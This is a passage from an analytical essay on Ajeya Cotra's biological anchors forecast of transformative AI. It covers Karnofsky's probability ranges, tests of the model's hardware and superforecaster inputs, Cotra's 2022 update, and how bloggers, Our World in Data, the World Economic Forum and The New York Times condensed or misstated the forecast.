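Both concessions weaken a forecast for the whole century less than a forecast of a particular year. If the brute-force run would work, anyone who finds a cheaper method can use it sooner, so the year the run becomes affordable is something like a latest date. Karnofsky called this a "soft upper bound" in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, his answer to Yudkowsky's essay, and quoted passages of the 2020 report where Cotra reasons the same way. Other routes to transformative AI can then only bring the date forward. Missing data or practice environments can push it back, and that delay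 could be enough to make a fifteen-year forecast wrong. But Karnofsky thought that over eighty years, developers with plenty of computing power and strong incentives would have time to deal with most obstacles.

### The ranges

On Cotra's trends, developers could pay by 2060 for what Karnofsky considered arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had forty years to work on everything else. He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He usually takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowered this one to 50% because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof. He could sympathise with anyone who said between 25% and 75%. He would ask anyone below 25% why forty years and abundant computing should not be enough, and anyone above 75% seemed to him too confident about an event so far off.

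By 2100, the trends would allow a developer to perform as many computations as all the animals in history. The eighty years until then were also longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he was writing. He accepted any probability from one third to 90% for transformative AI by that date, though he was only "somewhat" sympathetic to the lower end.

His probability for transformative AI by 2036 ranged from 10% to 50%. He could imagine it concretely, especially if profitable AI attracted investment that sped up progress in chips and algorithms, making AI more profitable still. But every story he had heard depended on several uncertain things going right, and if the hardest tasks required long-horizon training, nobody would be able to afford that training in time.

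Karnofsky set these ranges by combining the report with informal judgement about what it omits. He put the edges at the points beyond which he "would have a hard time seeing where someone was coming from". The report supports the lower edges better than the upper ones, because an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive is not evidence against an early arrival. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky granted that anyone who expected transformative AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology would find no argument in the report for changing their mind. His 50% ceiling for 2036 therefore rested mainly on his view that the case for such an early date was weak.

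The claim about 2100 depends on better algorithms as well as cheap chips. On Cotra's assumptions, a dollar buys at most about 10^23 FLOP by then, and 1% of the richest country's GDP is roughly $2 trillion if its economy grows by 3% a year. The largest affordable training run would therefore be about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, while the median for the evolution anchor is 10^41. To close that gap, better algorithms would have to cut the requirement by a factor of about 500,000, or halve it nineteen times. At her rates that takes roughly forty to sixty years, so it fits into the century unless progress first reaches the limit she set. Karnofsky's picture of a developer matching the computation of evolution therefore holds only for effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms, the input she researched least.

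A single year is also open to an objection that a range mostly avoids. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that any forecast will put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fitted the rule, and he suspected that the report's adjustable inputs had let it reach a psychologically comfortable number. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had medians of fifteen years or less based on their own interpretations of the report. He also thought that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the past few decades, and that Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive beside the common assumption that nothing like human-level AI was close. If readers can get such different medians from the same report, it is a poor way to find a year, but that does not weaken the argument about bounds.

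### Eighty years of cheaper computing

Affordable training runs support a high probability of transformative AI by 2100 only if computing keeps getting cheaper for much of the century and more computing makes AI systems more capable.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* summarises an objection by the blogger nostalgebraist, that Cotra's whole model is a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for the falling price of computing. If the price falls for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of computing, even the absurd amount needed to simulate evolution, so the biology contributes very little to the forecast.

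Nostalgebraist tested this by changing the assumption about the price of computing. Cotra's own assumptions give a 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100. The probability falls to 52% if a dollar never buys more than about 900 times as much computing as it did at the start, and to 34% if computing never gets cheaper. More than half of the 78% therefore comes from cheaper hardware. The other 34% is almost exactly Karnofsky's lower limit, but it depends on growth in spending and on the algorithms forecast, which nostalgebraist trusted even less.

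The probabilities for the next ten or twenty years depend much less on this assumption, because the price has little time to fall. An error in the assumption would therefore weaken the claim about the century more than a claim about 2036.

Cotra thought her price forecast was most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" beyond that, and she had not interviewed any hardware experts. A reader of Matthew Barnett's forum post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gave one reason for doubt. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every twenty-five. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC spent $17 billion on a factory that opened in 2020, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as world GDP by about 2080, so factory costs must stop growing at that rate before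 then. This does not show that the price of computing would stop falling, but it makes an eighty-year extrapolation look optimistic.

Scott Alexander replied in 2026 that Moore's law is only one of many background assumptions, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful for calculating when transformative AI will arrive if those assumptions hold. The comparison is too generous to the model because a forecaster can safely ignore meteors, but there is a serious chance that computing will stop getting cheaper before 2100. Cotra herself expected the price to level off.

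Alexander's other, stronger reply is that AGI now seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the price of computing late in the century hardly matters. This supports Karnofsky's conclusion about the century, but with evidence from the 2020s that he did not have in 2021, when he had to rely on the long extrapolation.

### Turning computing into ability

Yudkowsky's essay briefly considered a soft upper bound, but he objected that it assumes the method can work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would mostly stop improving "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky answered that something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades of further innovation. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true", whereas Yudkowsky had called the original tentative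 and probably false.

Events have supported Karnofsky on this point. In his review, Alexander attributes the improvement in AI since 2020 largely to more computing, and finds that the measured relationship between computing and performance has mostly held. The main recent break in the trends came around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computing while answering. Alexander did not think this was the kind of new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. So more computing has produced more ability over the range that developers have tried. This is weaker evidence that the amount of computing given by any particular anchor would be enough for transformative AI.

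The evolution anchor matters most for claims about 2100 because it serves as an upper bound on the computation anyone could need. Karnofsky considered it very conservative, since machine learning can make much faster progress than natural selection. But Cotra's figure counts only the computation in animals' brains, and repeating evolution would also require simulating their environment. For this reason, a participant in a forum discussion, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, was dissatisfied with its use as an upper bound. Cotra had thought the brains would probably account for most of the computation, but she was not confident.

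Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme. They estimated the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and converted it to FLOP at the rate at which a human brain or a whole human body turns energy into computation. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, both a little below Cotra's 10^41, so her count of the brains may be somewhat high. They had first wanted to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment but made little progress, so they did not answer that objection.

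A longer horizon does not answer a reader who doubts that the anchors are relevant. Without the 10% that Cotra reserved for none of them being enough, her model gives about an 87% probability by 2100. To reach Karnofsky's floor of one third from the model alone, a reader must be almost 40% confident that some anchor is enough. Karnofsky found it hard to understand a probability below that floor, but a person who thinks brains reveal little about machines could easily hold one.

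Even defenders of the method worried about some of its foundations. Cotra's adjustment from brains to machines assumes that human designs trail natural ones by a similar factor in different fields. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thought the support for this was very small and fragile, and pointed to a single eight-page document. The same commenter still considered biological anchors the least bad way to predict timelines that had been tried.

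### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate shorter-range predictions) made predictions about threats to humanity. Some of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, puts the superforecasters' answers into that model. The tournament had no question about how much computation a transformative model needs, so Hadshar left Cotra's distribution for that unchanged.

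The 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each question expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 for Cotra. They thought the largest training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion. They expected this cost to double every 8.4 years after that, compared with Cotra's two to two and a half. They were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, expecting the computation required to halve every 1.6 years, although that question covered only image recognition up to 2030.

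| Inputs for price, spending and algorithms | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2050 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 61% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The most aggressive and most conservative rows set all three inputs to the optimistic and pessimistic ends, respectively, of the superforecasters' own ranges. A companion article, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, puts the median at about 2080. The later date fits the model's other results better, since the model gives a 35% probability by 2070.

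The superforecasters' median inputs delay the median year by forty years and cut the probability of transformative AI by 2050 by more than half, but they lower the probability by 2100 only from 78% to 61%. Slower trends delay every anchor, but the ones that require less compute still become affordable before the end of the century. On the superforecasters' figures, the largest training run in 2100 would use a few times 10^33 FLOP. A ten- or twentyfold gain from algorithms would bring that to 3 × 10^34, the median for the heavily weighted medium-horizon anchor.

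Of Karnofsky's three claims, the one about the century holds up best when superforecasters choose the trends. For 2100, their inputs give 31% to 71%, so only the most conservative case falls below his minimum of one third, and only slightly. Judging by the results for 2050 and 2070, their median inputs would give a little over 25% for 2060, which is barely inside his range. For 2036, the median inputs would give less than his minimum of 10%.

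The claim about the century still depends on the same anchors, however. Hadshar warned that the model is very sensitive to the amount of computation that training requires, and that with a low enough requirement even the superforecasters' slow trends are consistent with very early dates. With a high enough requirement, transformative AI would not arrive this century. Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* that the final distribution would have been much wider if Cotra had allowed for uncertainty in the trends. That would probably have raised the probability of a very early date and lowered the 78% probability of transformative AI by 2100.

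The superforecasters did not believe the model's results. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. This is easier to meet than Cotra's condition, which works out at growth of about 30% a year. The superforecasters gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, far below the lowest figure Karnofsky could sympathise with.

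In the tournament, though, they gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Much of their disagreement with Karnofsky may therefore have been about what such machines would do to the economy. Their answers were not very consistent. In the survey, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but they had given a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

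The superforecasters' inputs soon proved too cautious. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the largest training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, and that computing was already cheaper than either they or Cotra had predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four measures of AI progress, compared with 24.6% for AI experts. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Their trends are therefore more useful as a pessimistic test of Cotra's model than as a correction to it, and even with those trends the model gives better than even odds of transformative AI by 2100.

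## How a spread of probabilities became one year

Karnofsky defended wide ranges, but he had introduced Cotra's forecast in narrower terms. In his 2021 summary of her method, he wrote that the reports behind his posts were almost entirely about forecasting "one number: the year by which transformative AI will be developed". He did give probabilities for several dates. But the phrase reduces a probability distribution to a single year, and it refers to when transformative AI will be built, whereas Cotra's model estimates when somebody could afford the training run. Other writers later confused the model's result with Cotra's own opinion, described transformative AI as human-level AI, and called a 50% chance likely. Some of these changes only condense the forecast, while others alter what it claims.

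### From "affordable" to "developed"

Cotra told Filan that the date when training transformative AI becomes affordable was her "proxy" for the date when it arrives. Scott Alexander treated the two dates as the same in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the cost of training falls until somebody is willing to pay it and buys human-level AI, and "that will be the year human-level AI happens". That sentence leaves out the other routes and obstacles that Cotra had allowed for.

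By Cotra's own figures, changing the claim from "somebody could afford the training run" to "somebody will develop transformative AI" makes little difference to the odds. Her spreadsheet gives about an 8% chance that somebody could afford the run by 2030 and 17% by 2036, and her overall probability of transformative AI by 2036 was 15%. The change matters more for checking the forecast. Researchers measure the price of computing, the largest budgets and the progress of algorithms, so a claim about affordability can be tested along the way. A claim that somebody will develop transformative AI by 2052 cannot be tested that way, and it sounds like a prediction about AI companies although it comes from comparing a cost with a budget.

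### One report, several medians

Writers who wanted a single date from Cotra's curve took the median, but they did not all arrive at the same year.

| Median year | Who gave it | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Cotra, for her view in 2020 | Her overall judgement, as a round number |
| 2052 | Alexander, 2022 | The year the model's curve crosses 50% |
| 2053 | Alexander, 2026 | His starting point for a comparison with Davidson's 2023 version of the model |
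| 2055 | Karnofsky, 2021 | His reading of the 2020 report |
| 2060 | Karnofsky, 2021 | His own forecast, which also draws on other evidence |
| 2043 | Alexander, 2026 | Davidson's version, in which AI speeds up its own development |
| 2040 | Cotra, August 2022 | Her revised personal view |

Hadshar explains that 2050 was Cotra's median with everything taken into account, while 2052 came from the model. The model gave about a 46% probability that the necessary computation would be within reach by 2050, so its curve crosses 50% a little later. Karnofsky's 2055 is probably the model's result rounded up. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, which checked his post, gives the probabilities in Cotra's report as 50% by 2050 and 18% by 2036. Alexander gave 2052 in 2022 and 2053 in 2026 without explaining the difference.

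Dates from 2050 to 2055 are the same forecast rounded differently. The five-year difference is small, given that Cotra thought reasonable medians could be half a century apart. But 2060, 2043 and 2040 are different forecasts, and a writer who quotes any of them as the 2020 report's finding is mistaken.

Even a correctly quoted median leaves out most of the forecast. Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive between 2045 and 2059 could have a median of 2052, the same as Cotra's model. That person would see no chance of it by 2036, while the model's probability is about one in six. The median alone therefore doesn't show how likely transformative AI is in the next ten to twenty years, which is what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. Still, a writer who describes 2052 as the "median" or the year of "even odds" has shortened the forecast without misstating it.

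### The 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra published new probabilities in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. They expressed her overall opinion, which had changed gradually over two years rather than in response to any one event.

| Probability of transformative AI | Cotra's view in 2020 | Cotra's view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by about 2032 | by about 2026 |
| 15% | by 2036 | by 2030 |
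| 35% | – | by 2036 |
| 50% | by about 2050 | by about 2040 |
| 60% | by about 2064 | by about 2050 |

Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040, and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. That roughly triples the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54. Cotra took this to mean that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. Her odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5. Reporting only the change in the median therefore leaves out the part of the forecast where she had changed her mind most.

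Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine-learning research and engineering. If people alone would need ten more years to find out how to train an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field progress ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might be enough.

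The lower bar also made shorter training horizons more plausible. Cotra had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The obvious way to train that ability is to have the model master one unfamiliar skill after another, each of which would take a person hours or longer, and this had raised her estimate of the horizon. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that the compute needed for such training was falling, but she now thought that a model could speed up AI research without it. Such a model could learn from a vast amount of code, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself, whereas much of the thinking behind a biology experiment never reaches the published paper.

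Cotra also added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one second, compared with about 32 seconds for the middle of her old short-horizon range. In her formula, training computation is proportional to the horizon, so the new anchor needs about a thirtieth as much computation as the middle of that range.

She gave less weight to her other reasons:

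- She had projected spending, hardware and algorithms as simple trend lines without much thought. Profitable AI would attract more investment than the trends implied, and AI might soon help with the research itself.
- Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had continued to improve with scale. She had already given an 80% chance that it would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation, which is the combined weight of every anchor except evolution, so this moved her only modestly.
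- Progress on some tests of AI ability had been notably faster than forecasters expected, though she was unsure how much this should count.
- A dollar had bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. She had used an ageing chip and a rental price well above what big companies pay, and she had underestimated how fully developers use their chips.

Two developments pushed Cotra's forecast later. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she had expected. And in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla result, which implies that training data should grow in proportion to a network's size, N, rather than to N^0.8, as Cotra's report had it. For a network 10,000 times the size of GPT-3, the new rule calls for 10,000 times as much data, compared with about 1,600 times under the old one.

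Some readers objected that a more efficient way to train can only bring transformative AI closer. That is true of the computation needed to reach a given level of skill, but Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparing it with the brain, and a network of that size now needed about six times more data.

The price correction and the Chinchilla result are the easiest of these to convert into years. On Cotra's 2020 trends, a training run becomes about 1.7 times more affordable each year around the middle of the century. A nearly tenfold correction to the price therefore accounts for about four years, and the extra data cancels about three of them. Most of the ten-year change in her median must come from her other reasons, especially her new view of what kind of AI would be enough. People who hear that an expert's forecast moved from 2050 to 2040 will probably assume that AI progressed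 faster than she expected, but she ranked that low among her reasons.

Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast, which adds 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but only one point a year over the following decade. Cotra answered that spending on AI was rising fast because it had started low. If this boom had not produced transformative AI by sometime in the 2040s or 2050s, developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep raising that amount quickly. She conceded that a 10% chance by 2026 looked a bit too high and was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028. She expected all the figures to be "pretty volatile" and described social pressures that might have biased them in either direction.

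Cotra still did not expect a sudden leap in ability from the discovery of a "deep core of intelligence". She gave only about a 15% chance that training transformative AI would cost less than $10 billion. Her most confident conclusion from the exercise was that radical change soon enough to matter for ordinary planning was "a real, live possibility". She was unsure how much the difference between a median of 2050 and one of 2040 mattered for decisions, and thought it would mainly affect her own behaviour by making her express more urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

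### A title that had to fit on one line

Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, recommended the update to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. The body of the post gives 2040 as Cotra's median, but the title omits the word "median". A commenter asked for the title to include it, along with the 15% chance by 2030, so that nobody would think Cotra expected the world to be safe until 2040. Stein-Perlman replied that the original title had included "median", but the forum's front page limits titles to one line, and the extra word left no room for "2040".

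Forum regulars knew that a timeline is a set of probabilities and that people usually quote the median, so the title was just shorthand to them. Other readers could take it to mean that Cotra expected no transformative AI before 2040, although she had just given a 35% chance by 2036.

### Transformative, human-level or general

Alexander began his 2022 essay by correctly defining transformative AI as an AI that brings about a change as impressive as the industrial revolution. He added that such an AI would probably have to be about as smart as humans, and then mostly wrote "human-level AI" instead. Later, while explaining Yudkowsky's suspicion of forecasts that always land thirty years away, he described a report that "predicted strong AI in 2052", using an older name for human-level AI. That phrase leaves out the spread of probabilities, the question of affordability and the economic definition.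 In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he called the headline prediction "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s".

AGI is easily substituted for transformative AI in Cotra's forecast, because she defined her target by economic growth but used the human brain to estimate the computation required. That estimate arguably fits a machine with human abilities better than it fits a growth rate. Davidson made the substitution openly in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might advance to human level and beyond. He used her framework to forecast AGI, meaning AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. In a footnote, he explained that her explicit target was transformative AI and argued that the framework works for either.

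The two targets can still differ. Superforecasters, for example, thought AGI far more likely than explosive growth. The distinction became more important after Cotra's update, because her new median assumed that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, even if it fell well short of human ability in many other areas. She thought stronger systems would follow quickly, so human-level AI might not arrive much later than 2040, but her update didn't give a separate estimate for it.

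### From Cotra to the World Economic Forum

*The brief history of artificial intelligence*, an essay by Our World in Data founder Max Roser dated 6 December 2022, shows how quickly AI and the computation used to train it have grown, then asks what might come next. Roser calls Cotra's work perhaps the most widely discussed study of its kind. He explains that she asked when the computation to train an AI system could match that of the human brain, because such a system "would match the capabilities of a human brain". He reports that in her latest update she estimated a 50% probability that somebody will develop such "transformative AI" by 2040.

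Roser kept the probability and attributed it to the right person, but his account of the method is misleading. The anchor that best fits his description is the human lifetime, which comes to 10^24 FLOP before Cotra's adjustments and to which Cotra gives a weight of only 5%. Elsewhere in the essay he says that Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5 billion petaFLOP, which is 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, his description therefore implies that an AI with the capabilities of a human brain should already have existed when he wrote. Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor requires about ten billion times as much computation as Google used to train PaLM.

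His wording also suggests that 2040 is a result of the computation study, but it is Cotra's personal view, which she reached partly by lowering the bar. He corrects this in an endnote, where he traces the figure to her update on her personal timelines and says that the update shortened her median by ten years. He adds that her earlier median, around 2050, was for when the computation "may become affordable", and gives 2040 and 2090 as her aggressive and conservative scenarios. The essay therefore uses 2040 for both the aggressive scenario in the 2020 report and the median of her 2022 opinion.

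Roser's short passage on Cotra merges human-level AI and transformative AI, though he distinguishes them in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, an article the history refers readers to. There he explains that "human-level AI" describes what a system can do, while "transformative AI" describes its effect on the world.

Our World in Data lets anyone reuse its work, and the World Economic Forum republished the essay as *How has AI developed over the years and what's next?* This version opens with a four-point summary that refers to Roser as "an expert", so the Forum's editors presumably wrote it. According to the last point, he predicts that by 2040 "there will likely be a transformative AI system" that can match the human brain.

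The bullet point turns a 50% probability into "likely", which ordinarily means more probable than not. Cotra's estimate left an equal chance that no such system would exist by 2040, and her probability for 2050 was no higher than 60%. The bullet point also attributes the forecast to Roser, who was reporting Cotra's estimate. When Roser discussed AI's ability to write, he left open whether progress would slow down or end.

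The Forum left the 50% and Cotra's name unchanged in the body of the article, so a reader who went past the summary could find the original claim. That reader could not find the scenarios, because the reprint has no endnotes. The Forum states at the bottom of the page that the views in the article are "those of the author alone", which makes Roser responsible for a prediction he had not made.

"Likely" would have been a fair word for a later date. Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI an almost 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and Roser wrote in an article on expert forecasts that most experts see a considerable likelihood of it this century. Combining "likely" with 2040 makes the claim much easier to refute. If 2041 comes without transformative AI, the Forum's version will have been wrong, but that outcome will neither confirm nor contradict Cotra's 50% estimate.

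### How "AGI" lost its meaning

Writers who replaced "transformative AI" with "AGI" were using a term whose meaning was changing. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the concept of AGI had become "more and more watered down" as it became more mainstream. She gave the example of a panel at DealBook, a business event in New York, where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do and asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030. Seven or eight of the ten panellists raised their hands. Cotra did not, because she expected it somewhat later. The moderator then asked whether AI would create or destroy more jobs over the next ten years, and eight of the ten thought it would create more.

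Cotra found it hard to see how people would have more jobs once machines could do everything the best human experts can do. When she pressed the others, they quickly backed away from the moderator's definition of AGI, and some said that AGI more or less existed already. She thought this led people to conclude that AGI is not a big deal, since by their definition it is already here or coming soon and life goes on much as before. They then expect the next 25 years to bring roughly as much change as the last 25. Cotra sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

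A definition based on economic growth is harder to dilute in this way, because a company cannot declare that the world economy has started doubling every two and a half years. But it is also hard to use in forecasts about particular AI systems, and Cotra's later estimates are about what machines can do. In a 2023 dialogue, *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of thirteen years, or around 2036, for AI to be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. By 2026 she expected that AI able to beat the best human experts at any task done remotely on a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s. The dates 2050, 2040, 2036 and the early 2030s are for different events, so they do not show how far her view of any single event has moved.

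## Newspapers, podcasts and books

General readers heard of Cotra's forecast from bloggers, columnists and podcast hosts, since few would read a 169-page draft with a spreadsheet attached. These writers and hosts chose which numbers to repeat and how much of their arguments to base on them.

Scott Alexander gave an unusually full account of Cotra's report in *Biological Anchors* in February 2022. He was summarising Yudkowsky's dialogues about AI safety and had to explain the report before covering the dialogue that attacks it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released the essay as an episode the next day.

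Alexander gave Cotra's probabilities for 2031, 2052 and 2100, which show most of the forecast's spread. He told readers that the foundation behind the report was a major funder of AI safety and that the result would probably affect millions of dollars in grants. He also said that Cotra's fiancé, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had helped her.

He admitted that some of the arithmetic looked odd, and he could hardly believe that anyone had estimated the computation in evolution. He objected to the genome anchor because the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours, so genome size is a poor guide to what a genome produces. He guessed that Cotra would answer that each such problem throws off the estimate by only a few factors of ten and that the errors probably cancel out.

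The agreement between the results made Alexander more nervous. The estimates of training computation ran from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, yet four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. The median forecast on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, was 2052, and the survey by Grace and colleagues pointed to about 2060. He wrote that an optimist would think of the many proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, which all reach the same result, while a pessimist would suspect that everyone was adjusting the numbers until they looked reasonable.

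The agreement among the anchors is weaker evidence than it seems, because all six rely on the same projected trends, which make a training run about 1.7 times more affordable each year around the middle of the century. While those trends last, two anchors that differ a thousandfold in FLOP give dates only about thirteen years apart. The Metaculus forecasters may also have read the report, as Alexander noted. The survey came before the report, so the report could not have influenced it.

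### A ship the size of the Moon

Yudkowsky had written his attack as an invented conversation between himself, his younger selves and famous AI scientists. Alexander made a similar point with a simpler story. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space, and he uses the Moon's size as his anchor because the Moon already does so. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long, and the largest ships were doubling in length roughly every eighteen years. Alexander used a deliberately rough figure of 350,000 metres for the Moon's width, which is 1,750 times the ship's length, or nearly eleven doublings. The scientist therefore predicts that spaceships will arrive in 2052. Alexander admitted that he had fudged the numbers to match Cotra's median.

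Cotra's critics think she measures computation when AI researchers lack an understanding of how to make a machine think, much as the scientist measures length when he lacks an understanding of rockets. Alexander found a partial answer in her report, that computation can substitute for understanding. A program could in principle play Go by searching every possible game, though it would need vastly more computing than exists. Insight then amounts to doing the same job with fewer FLOP, which Cotra already counts as algorithmic progress. But Alexander has his Victorian make a similar defense, that one could stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it into space, and that he was only trying to make ships more efficient than that.

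Yudkowsky doubted that insight behaves like a steady gain in efficiency. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, researchers using 2006 methods and about fifty times as much computing should be able to match anything AI did in 2021. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to work out how to train networks with many layers.

Alexander reprinted several replies from forum users. Mark Xu argued that any given method benefits from extra computing only up to a point, and that new methods help largely by raising that point. Christiano offered figures from chess. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold. But more computing alone could not have brought the old program up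 to the standard of 2015. Hardware therefore helped more in matching an old standard, but better algorithms were needed to reach a new one. Transformative AI would be a new standard, so the chess figures only partly support Cotra's method.

Yudkowsky also expected new methods to bring human-level AI sooner than Cotra thought. Alexander considered this harder to argue, since earlier forecasters such as Moravec had erred by expecting it too soon. One reader of Astral Codex Ten drew the opposite conclusion from the same objection, that Cotra's date was a lower bound. The reader compared forecasting AI from when enough FLOP would be available to forecasting fusion power from when factories could make the magnets. Yudkowsky gave few numbers that readers could compare with Cotra's. Alexander found that Yudkowsky had once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely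 seriously. Yudkowsky thought that naming years was bad for his own thinking, and conceded only that he seemed to act as if his median were well before 2050.

Alexander said the report's effect on his views was not "literally zero". He already expected AI around 2050, based on Metaculus and the survey. He also thought the dispute had few practical consequences, because anyone with a promising safety research programme, whether it would take five years or thirty, could already get funding. In his closing joke, a student fears that the sun will explode in five seconds, and Cotra is the professor who says it will take five minutes. His readers therefore saw Cotra's forecast of even odds by 2052 presented as the cautious position.

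LessWrong later printed Alexander's essay in *The Carving of Reality*, the third volume of its Best of LessWrong books. The book includes it as a shorter replacement for the two texts it explains, Cotra's draft and Yudkowsky's essay.

### Thirty-five per cent by 2036

Six months after Alexander's essay, a much less specialised audience read about Cotra in The New York Times. In *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*, the technology columnist Kevin Roose (2022) described a few days of using DALL-E 2, a program that turns descriptions into pictures, and argued that AI was improving faster than most people realised. A version of the column appeared in print on the first page of Section B.

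Roose wrote that fewer experts now believed society had years or decades to prepare, and he used Cotra as his example. Two years earlier she had put the chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036 at 15%, and she had just raised it to 35%. He named the foundation that employed her and said she studied AI risk, but did not explain that the foundation funds work on that risk.

Both percentages are correct, and Roose was right to present them as Cotra's own estimates rather than results of the model. He left out her median of 2040 and did not explain how she reached her estimates, so readers had to infer that she still thought transformative AI would probably not arrive by 2036. His definition was also looser than hers. He described AI that brings large-scale change, "such as eliminating most white-collar knowledge jobs", which is probably easier to achieve than an economy growing ten times faster.

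Roose's explanation for the change is more misleading. He wrote that Cotra cited the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3. She had listed her lower bar for transformative AI as the first reason and ranked faster-than-expected progress well below it. Newspaper readers would therefore have taken the change as a measure of how fast AI was moving, when it was partly a change of definition. The online column linked to her post, where readers could check her reasons.

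Cotra's figures added urgency to Roose's argument, but it did not depend on them. He wanted politicians to learn about AI, companies to be open about what they were building, and journalists to stop illustrating stories about software with pictures of factory robots, none of which depends on a date. He devoted a paragraph to the sceptics, told readers he was not asking them to take a side, and argued that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 could become a powerful force even if the sceptics were right.

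### "More likely than not this century"

Karnofsky had reached the same newspaper's audience ten months earlier without citing any figures. The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021) is the transcript of a ninety-minute podcast. Klein, a columnist who had long donated through GiveWell, warned listeners that the conversation would go to "some very strange places".

When Klein asked why this century might matter so much, Karnofsky briefly argued that the distant future could be radically unfamiliar, that the right kind of AI could bring that future close, and that such AI looked more likely than not this century. He said a team at Open Philanthropy had spent several years looking for weak points in the thesis, but he did not mention Cotra, her report or a percentage.

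His case depended on that last claim. When Klein asked what would remain if such AI turned out to be impossible, Karnofsky answered that he would move "dramatically" toward expecting stagnation. Klein also asked where the raw materials for explosive growth would come from, how AI could speed up drug trials on human beings, and why a society that treats animals so badly should be trusted with digital people. He did not press Karnofsky on why anyone should expect such AI by 2100, though he told listeners that on some level he had a lot of trouble believing the wilder predictions. The show notes linked to Cold Takes, where the series includes a chapter on the biological anchors.

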